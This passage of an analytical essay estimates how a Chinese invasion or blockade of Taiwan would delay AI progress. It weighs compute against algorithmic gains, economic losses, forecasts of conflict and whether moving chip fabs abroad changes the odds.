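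*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a stronger reason to doubt that ideas could replace chips. Some improvements save far more compute in large models than in small ones. Developers who kept increasing their compute became more efficient by a factor of tens of thousands, while those who kept training at small scale gained much less. An idea discovered on eight GPUs can therefore save little compute until someone uses it on a hundred thousand. According to the paper, limits on compute, including those caused by chip supply problems, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

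The two findings are compatible because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to find an improvement, whereas the later paper is mainly about how much an improvement helps at different scales. After a war, labs could probably keep finding improvements for several years with the chips they had, but those improvements would help less than they would have in the larger models the labs had planned.

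AI systems that do research themselves make the question more important. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a METR study in November found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If AI can supply almost unlimited research labour, a lab might need fewer experiments to make the same progress.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it for AI research in two ways. Under its main model, labour can readily replace compute. Under an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is near zero, so extra researchers would add almost nothing without more chips. The data are too limited to settle which is right. Whitfill and colleagues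 in effect assume an elasticity near zero, and say their forecast would fail if AI researchers could drive progress without more compute.

AI models that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists separate bottlenecks in the compute for experiments, for running these models, and for training the next model. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would tighten all three at once. A lab could ease them by diverting chips that serve its paying customers, but it would lose income.

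Current models also have weaknesses in the skills that would help most in a shortage. A lab that can run fewer experiments has to choose them better, which takes judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models could get better at this quickly, given how fast they have improved at other research tasks.

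The forecast *AI 2027*, quoted in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. This split gives a rough range for the delay in AI capability. Suppose 15% of chip production survives, so that after five years compute is 2.5 years behind. AI would then be a little over one year behind if algorithms kept improving as fast as before, and 2.5 years behind if they slowed as much as compute. The actual delay would probably fall between these, and nearer the low end in the first year or two, while labs can still test most of their ideas on the chips they have.

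### A weaker economy

A war would also reduce the money available for AI. Economists have estimated the damage to the world economy in the first year or from the event as a whole:

| Estimate | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | $10.6 trillion (9.6% of world GDP) | 5.3% of world GDP |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | $10 trillion | $2.7 trillion (2.8% of world GDP) |
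| Rhodium Group, 2023 or earlier | Not given | $2 trillion |

Bloomberg Economics adds up the effects of missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. It assumes that the war and the blockade each last a year, though it expects a real blockade to end much sooner. It also assumes that factories cut production in line with their supply of chips. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely instead, the loss from a war would exceed 15% of world GDP. In the main war scenario, American GDP would fall by 6.6% and South Korea's by 23%. South Korea's loss would matter for AI because the country makes most of the memory.

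The other estimates are less detailed. The Institute for Economics and Peace, whose figures Vision of Humanity publishes, estimates that a blockade would shrink Taiwan's economy by nearly 40%, compared with 12.5% in Bloomberg's model, even though its estimate of the global loss is lower than Bloomberg's. The two models evidently differ on how much of the damage would spread beyond Taiwan. *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions* (Hunter, 2023) cites the Rhodium figure without describing the method.

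AI investment could fall by more than the economy as a whole, because investors have little reason to pay for new data centres if there are no chips to put in them. Bloomberg Economics points out that American share prices and capital spending depend heavily on optimism about AI, and that a market crash and a slump in investment could make the economic losses larger than it estimates.

The losses from scarce money and scarce chips would partly overlap. While Taiwan's fabs were shut, AI companies could not spend their full budgets on new chips, so smaller budgets would reduce their compute only slightly. Lack of money would do more harm later, when governments and chipmakers had to pay for emergency fabs during a recession, and again once chips became plentiful. The OpenAI projection gives some idea of how large that harm could be. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, slower growth in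 spending was enough to delay a milestone by four years, even with every fab in Taiwan still running.

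## How likely a conflict is and whether dispersal changes the odds

Recent forecasts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at roughly 2–11% a year, and one puts the chance of a blockade slightly higher. US officials think an invasion is unlikely before 2028 but more likely afterwards. New fabs in other countries would reduce the damage to AI from either event. They might also change the chance of a conflict, because Taiwan's importance in chips could deter an attack, invite one, or draw the United States into the fighting. These effects look small next to those of politics in Beijing, Taipei and Washington, at least while most AI chips still come from Taiwan.

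### Forecasts of an invasion

The main question on this risk on the forecasting site Metaculus is *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). In November 2025, its 886 forecasters gave a 10% chance of an invasion before 2028, down from 20% earlier that year. Part of the fall came from there being less time left before 2028. But if the yearly risk had stayed the same, the forecast would still have been about 15% or more, so the forecasters had also lowered their estimate of the yearly risk.

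The odds of an invasion are higher on Manifold, where people bet play money. Its market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* rose from 32% to 35%, probably in the spring of 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Continuum Economics' *Taiwan* put the chance of an invasion or full blockade in 2027 at 5–10%.

| Source | Date of forecast | Invasion before | Chance | Rough yearly rate |
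|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2023 | 2030 | 29% | 5% |
| Metaculus | 2023 | 2035 | 40% | 4% |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | 2030 | 30% | 7% |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | 2035 | 41% | 5% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Manifold | About spring 2026 | 2030 | 35% | 11% |
| Continuum Economics | Mid-2026 | During 2027 (includes a full blockade) | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The Metaculus totals hardly changed between 2023 and early 2025, although almost two years had passed without an invasion. The same total over a shorter period means a higher yearly risk. By November 2025 the yearly risk had dropped back to about its 2023 level.

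Manifold's 35% is probably too high. Someone who thinks it is wrong has to tie up play money until 2030 to earn a small profit, so few people bother to correct it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, the forum post discussed earlier, quoted Manifold odds of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027. Its author thought that was a bit high and had bet against it.

### Forecasts of a blockade

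Metaculus has a separate question on a full-scale blockade. In November 2025, its 90 forecasters gave a 40% chance before 2030 and 70% before 2035, which works out at about 12% a year.

Other forecasts are hard to reconcile with that. Improve the News Foundation's *Metaculus*, a page of claims, quotes a Metaculus forecast of a 10% chance that China would attack or blockade Taiwan during 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports a December 2025 consensus of only 1% for an invasion, a blockade or an attack on the main island within six months, or about 2% a year. An event that includes a blockade must be at least as likely as the blockade alone, so either these groups disagree by a factor of six or the Metaculus forecasters expected most of the risk to come after 2026.

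The RAND forecast was right, and 2026 has almost ended without a blockade. This is only weak evidence for the lower rate, because even at 12% a year there would be an 88% chance of no blockade in a given year.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 70% |
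| RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack | Six months | 1% |
| Metaculus | For 2026 | Attack or blockade | 2026 | 10% |
| Continuum Economics | Mid-2026 | Full quarantine | 2027–28 | 20% |

Continuum Economics raised its estimate of the chance of a quarantine above its earlier 10–15% because of recent activity by China's coast guard. It thinks a step beyond radio requests to ships is more likely than not in 2027 or 2028. But its estimate also counts a quarantine of only one of Taiwan's smaller islands, which would not affect the fabs.

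The more likely kinds of conflict also do less lasting damage to chip production. In the example used earlier, a year-long blockade that left the fabs intact would set AI compute back by about ten months, compared with several years if the fabs were destroyed.

### Officials expect little before 2028

US intelligence agencies assessed in March 2026 that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification, according to The Standard's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026). On 1 October, Reuters reported that US officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. The story, published in The Straits Times as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), relies on two current officials, a former official and one other person, all anonymous.

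Their two main reasons were that Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has delayed the military's preparations and that Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government.

By March 2026, the purges had left only Xi and one general on the Central Military Commission, which oversees 15 departments and five regional commands. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, thought an attack was unlikely under those conditions and expected the party congress in late 2027 to select the next full commission. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) reports that the party's Central Committee ratified the expulsion of 16 more senior officers in October 2026.

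The 2028 election could instead raise the risk. The people who spoke to Reuters said China might increasingly look to force if the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth term. In local elections on 28 November 2026, the DPP won 10 of the 22 top posts, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026) concludes in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* that this result makes a DPP victory in 2028 more likely.

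After Trump's May summit with Xi, however, some of his own advisers feared that China could move against Taiwan within five years, before the American chip supply was ready, according to an Axios report cited in Kapper (2026), *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?*. The two views are compatible, because the five-year window includes 2028 to 2031, when the officials also expect more danger.

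### China's drills in November 2026

In early November, China held a large, unannounced exercise around Taiwan and across the western Pacific. Officials in Taipei called it "silent intimidation" ahead of major international meetings, according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). A Taiwanese security official said that China had more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels in the region at the peak. AiSeek's *China's Taiwan-region drills involved more than 100 vessels at their peak* (2026) describes this as more than in China's last named exercise, Justice Mission 2025. About 70 vessels were still there on 13 November. The month also included a record day of Chinese military activity, according to Connell's *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (2026).

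Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, concludes that the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise.

A drill later in the month looked more like practice for an invasion. The Chinese military spent weeks in a bay in the province facing Taiwan, testing a way to land troops by linking civilian ships into a floating bridge, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese military tests new Taiwan landing tactics in coastal drills* (2026).

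These drills are better evidence of what China is learning to do than of when it will act. A military still testing how to get troops ashore is probably not about to invade, and a US official told Reuters that "way too many pieces" were missing. But a blockade needs fewer new skills, and if large unannounced exercises become routine, China could turn one into a blockade with very little warning.

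### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasting sites score predictions, which encourages people to update and penalizes exaggeration. They are more reliable over months than over a decade, because forecasters get no feedback on a question about 2035 until then. The 70% forecast for a blockade before 2035 comes from only 90 people and deserves much less weight than the 10% forecast for an invasion before 2028.

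Individual experts have a poor record of predicting when China might invade Taiwan. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists a US admiral who said in 2022 that the window for an invasion could open that year or the next. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in 2021 that an invasion could come within two years, and he said the same in 2023. China did not invade in either period. Such experts often want governments to prepare, and predicting an early invasion helps them make that case.

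Experts also disagree far more than the averages on forecasting sites suggest. *Rethinking the Threat* (2025), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, considers an invasion highly unlikely, partly because crossing the strait and fighting across Taiwan's terrain would be so hard. *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, an undated article from the US Air Force's Air University, calls an invasion likely within one to three years, because waiting would weaken China's position on 11 of the 13 factors the article considers.

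Surveys smooth out these differences, but they often ask about short periods. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) rates conflicts by their likelihood in the coming year, which helps officials set priorities but does not directly estimate the risk for 2030.

US officials have secret intelligence that forecasters lack. The officials' view deserves a lot of weight for 2027, because a large invasion force would be hard to hide, but less for 2030, because Xi may not have decided yet what he will do.

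### Why the time window matters

If the risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one conflict over T years is:

1 − (1 − yearly risk)^T

The superforecasters' 14% over five years, which the 2023 paper used, is about 3% a year, or only 6% over two years.

| Forecast behind the yearly rate | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly conflict, superforecasters, 2021 | 6% | 14% | 26% | 36% |
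| Invasion, Metaculus, November 2025 | 9% | 22% | 39% | 53% |
| Blockade, Metaculus, November 2025 | 22% | 46% | 71% | 84% |

The estimated risk therefore depends more on how long someone expects to wait for very capable AI than on which invasion forecast they trust. Moving from the first row to the second raises the risk by about half, while moving from two years to fifteen multiplies it by about six.

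The constant rate is a simplification, and US officials evidently don't believe the risk is constant. If the risk of invasion were 1% in 2027 and 5% in every later year, the chance of a war by the end of 2027 would be 1%, compared with 3% under the superforecasters' rate. By the end of 2028 it would be about 6% under either assumption. By the end of 2031 it would be 19%, compared with 14% under the superforecasters' rate.

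If very capable AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, a war is much less likely to come first than if it arrives in 2040, because there are fewer years in which one could start. But dispersal would hardly help if a war did start that early, because few of the new fabs and packaging plants abroad will be running by then. Chip production will be far more dispersed by 2040.

### A war that isn't about AI

Many AI forecasts assume that a conflict with China would mainly be about AI. In *AI 2027*, for example, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only in response to America's lead in computing power. In another scenario, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, after American cyberattacks on its AI projects.

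*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could easily come before either government takes AI that seriously. China is building landing barges and modifying civilian ferries for military use. Its leaders may think their position will weaken as growth slows and the population ages. Xi was 72 when the post appeared and may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

This criticism of the AI scenarios seems right to me. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than modern AI, and US officials now cite purges and elections as reasons to expect delay or danger. The post acknowledges that it wasn't written by a China expert or an experienced forecaster, but its argument doesn't depend on the exact odds.

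If a war starts for such reasons, moving fabs to Arizona will do little to prevent it. It would still reduce the damage, and that argument for dispersal holds whatever Xi wants.

AI could also become a target after the war started. The post suggests that if leaders came to see AI as decisive, they might attack fabs and data centres, assassinate researchers, or start secret national projects.

### The silicon shield

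According to the silicon shield theory, Taiwan's chips protect it because China would hurt itself by stopping production, and because other countries would defend Taiwan to keep the chips coming. If the theory is right, each fab that TSMC builds in Arizona makes Taiwan a little less safe.

The best evidence for the theory is the cost of a war, which Bloomberg Economics estimates at around a tenth of world GDP. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the cost would rise if the world also came to rely on Taiwan for AI infrastructure and innovation. A threat to Taiwan would then threaten AI everywhere, which would give allies a stronger reason to act. The institute recommends that Taiwan make itself harder to replace.

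Taiwan's chip production already deters China less than it used to. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) point out that American export controls have cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, so China has less to lose if their production stops. Much of the remaining economic harm to China would come from sanctions and lost trade, which would follow an invasion wherever the fabs were.

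The effect on the United States is harder to judge. In 2026 American AI companies depended heavily on Taiwan, but Trump held back about $14 billion of arms for the island, calling them a "negotiating chip". His government has responded to the dependence mainly by demanding that Taiwan move its factories. The Lowy Institute also warns that dominance in chips can bring tariffs and political pressure. Perhaps Trump would have done even less for a Taiwan without TSMC, but the dependence has not led to a firm American commitment.

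The protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry would also fade slowly. If Taiwan still has 80% of the relevant capacity in 2036, as its economy minister expects, the United States will still have most of its present reason to defend the island.

### Beijing's aims are older than TSMC

Critics of the silicon shield say chips never determined China's policy toward Taiwan. In the 1950s, three decades before TSMC existed, China fought over islands held by Taiwan. Xi has tied his legacy to unification, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China would want it regardless of any economic benefit from the island. Its best evidence is China's proposed ban on using foreign foundries, because a government that planned to capture TSMC would have less reason to end its companies' reliance on TSMC first.

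That is good evidence against the idea that China wants to seize the fabs. It is much weaker evidence that chips have no effect on the timing of a conflict, because a government preparing for a war that might destroy TSMC would also want its companies to stop relying on TSMC.

Others think Beijing is in no hurry. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) describes a building boom in Fujian, the province across from Taiwan, including a larger airport three kilometres from an island that Taiwan controls. Liu doubts that a government expecting war would invest so much there. The investment suggests long-term plans, but airports and railways are also useful to an army, and China may expect a short war.

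If politics decides whether China attacks, dispersal changes the odds little unless it weakens American deterrence. Xi could want Taiwan for political reasons and still hold back because he expects the United States to fight. If American leaders would fight partly for the chips, dispersal could weaken that deterrent by giving them less reason to fight, even if China never cared about the chips.

### When concentration invites an attack

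The opposite of the silicon shield argument is that Taiwan's chip factories make an attack more likely. The American lead in AI would depend on factories within range of Chinese missiles. If Chinese leaders came to believe that advanced AI will give the United States a decisive military advantage, and that China cannot get the chips to keep up, Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that their best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board", which would not require an invasion.

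Powers-Riggs and Bresnick make a more cautious version of the case. They cite American officials who describe AI as an arms race that neither side can risk losing, and they think this rhetoric, along with the export controls, could eventually lead Beijing to see it the same way. China has already answered American controls by restricting rare earths. In their view, politics would still matter most, but an attack could both achieve unification and slow American AI.

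On this view, dispersal makes Taiwan safer in the long run because destroying its fabs would no longer stop American AI, but the years before then could be more dangerous. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, and they warn that China might prefer to act while an attack would still do the most harm.

I doubt this closing window adds much urgency. Under the Taiwanese government's projections, it closes only slightly between 2030 and 2036, so China would lose little by waiting. Chinese leaders also may not believe that AI is about to become decisive. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that China seems more interested in using AI in fields such as robotics than in racing to AGI.

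An attack on the fabs might also fail to prevent the breakthrough China feared, because it would leave intact the chips already in American data centres, and those might be enough. China would have to strike before the United States had enough chips, and nobody knows how many that is. By the time the danger looked certain, it might be too late for an attack to help.

Stratechery proposes restoring China's dependence on TSMC by allowing Nvidia to sell chips to China and Chinese companies such as Huawei to order from TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese fabs. China would then lose its own supply of AI chips if it attacked Taiwan. But Chinese AI would also improve faster, which is why Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared selling the chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In 2026 the United States loosened its rules on Nvidia's sales to China but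 tightened its rules on TSMC's.

Selling chips and dispersing fabs both reduce the incentive for a preventive attack, but only dispersal also limits the damage if a war starts for some other reason.

### Could the chips pull the United States into a war?

Americans may not want the silicon shield to work, even if it does. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that protecting TSMC's plants is not a good enough reason to fight a nuclear power near its own coast. In theory, the Arizona fabs make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but Goldstein worries that TSMC's huge investment in them may come to look like a bribe that ties America to Taiwan's defence.

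The worry about Arizona seems overdone. A fab there gives the United States a stake in TSMC, but also a fallback if Taiwan is lost. As long as the Arizona plants need Taiwan for packaging and new processes, though, Goldstein has a point, because a war would also threaten the American investment.

His broader argument matters for AI because the prospect of American intervention probably makes China less likely to attack, but if China attacks anyway, intervention turns a war over one island into a war between great powers.

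Dispersal could make a war over Taiwan more likely but a wider war less likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a war over Taiwan is 14% over five years, and such a war would have a 25% chance of spreading far beyond Taiwan. The chance of a wider war is then 3.5%. Now suppose dispersal weakens deterrence, raising the chance of war to 20%, but also makes the United States less likely to join, lowering the chance that the war spreads to 15%. The chance of a wider war is then 3%.

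### How much the odds would have to rise

The expected harm from a conflict is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. If dispersal halves the harm, the probability would have to double to cancel the benefit. For example, a 14% chance over five years would have to rise to 28%.

Halving the harm takes a lot of dispersal. The table measures harm by the long-run delay in compute, assumes that output doubles every year, and starts from a case where 10% of production would survive.

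| Share that survives after dispersal | Long-run delay | Reduction in harm | Break-even chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.7 years instead of 3.3 | 18% | 17% |
| 32% | 1.6 years instead of 3.3 | About 50% | 28% |
| 42% | 1.3 years instead of 3.3 | 62% | 37% |

The first row roughly matches what Taiwan's economy minister expects for 2030, if all the American capacity could operate without Taiwan. In that row, a rise in the probability of conflict from 14% to 17% would cancel the whole benefit of dispersal. Forecasts differ by much more than that. But so little dispersal would leave Taiwan nearly as important as before, so there is little reason to expect even that rise.

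Larger amounts of dispersal seem unlikely to do more harm than good. Moving a third of production abroad, for example, would have to more than double the chance of war to do so, and I have seen no evidence for an effect that large. The purges and Taiwan's next election seem to influence officials' expectations much more than the location of fabs does. If concentration makes a preventive attack more likely, dispersal would reduce both the chance of war and the harm from one.

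The calculation overstates the benefit of dispersal by assuming that fabs outside Taiwan survive. In a war between great powers, missiles, sabotage or cyberattacks could reach fabs and data centres anywhere. Suppose a quarter of wars spread that far, and dispersal does not reduce the harm in those cases. If all wars would do equal harm without dispersal, halving the harm in the other wars lowers the total by only 37.5%, and the break-even chance falls from 28% to about 22%. If the wars that spread would do twice as much harm as the others without dispersal, the break-even chance falls to 20%.
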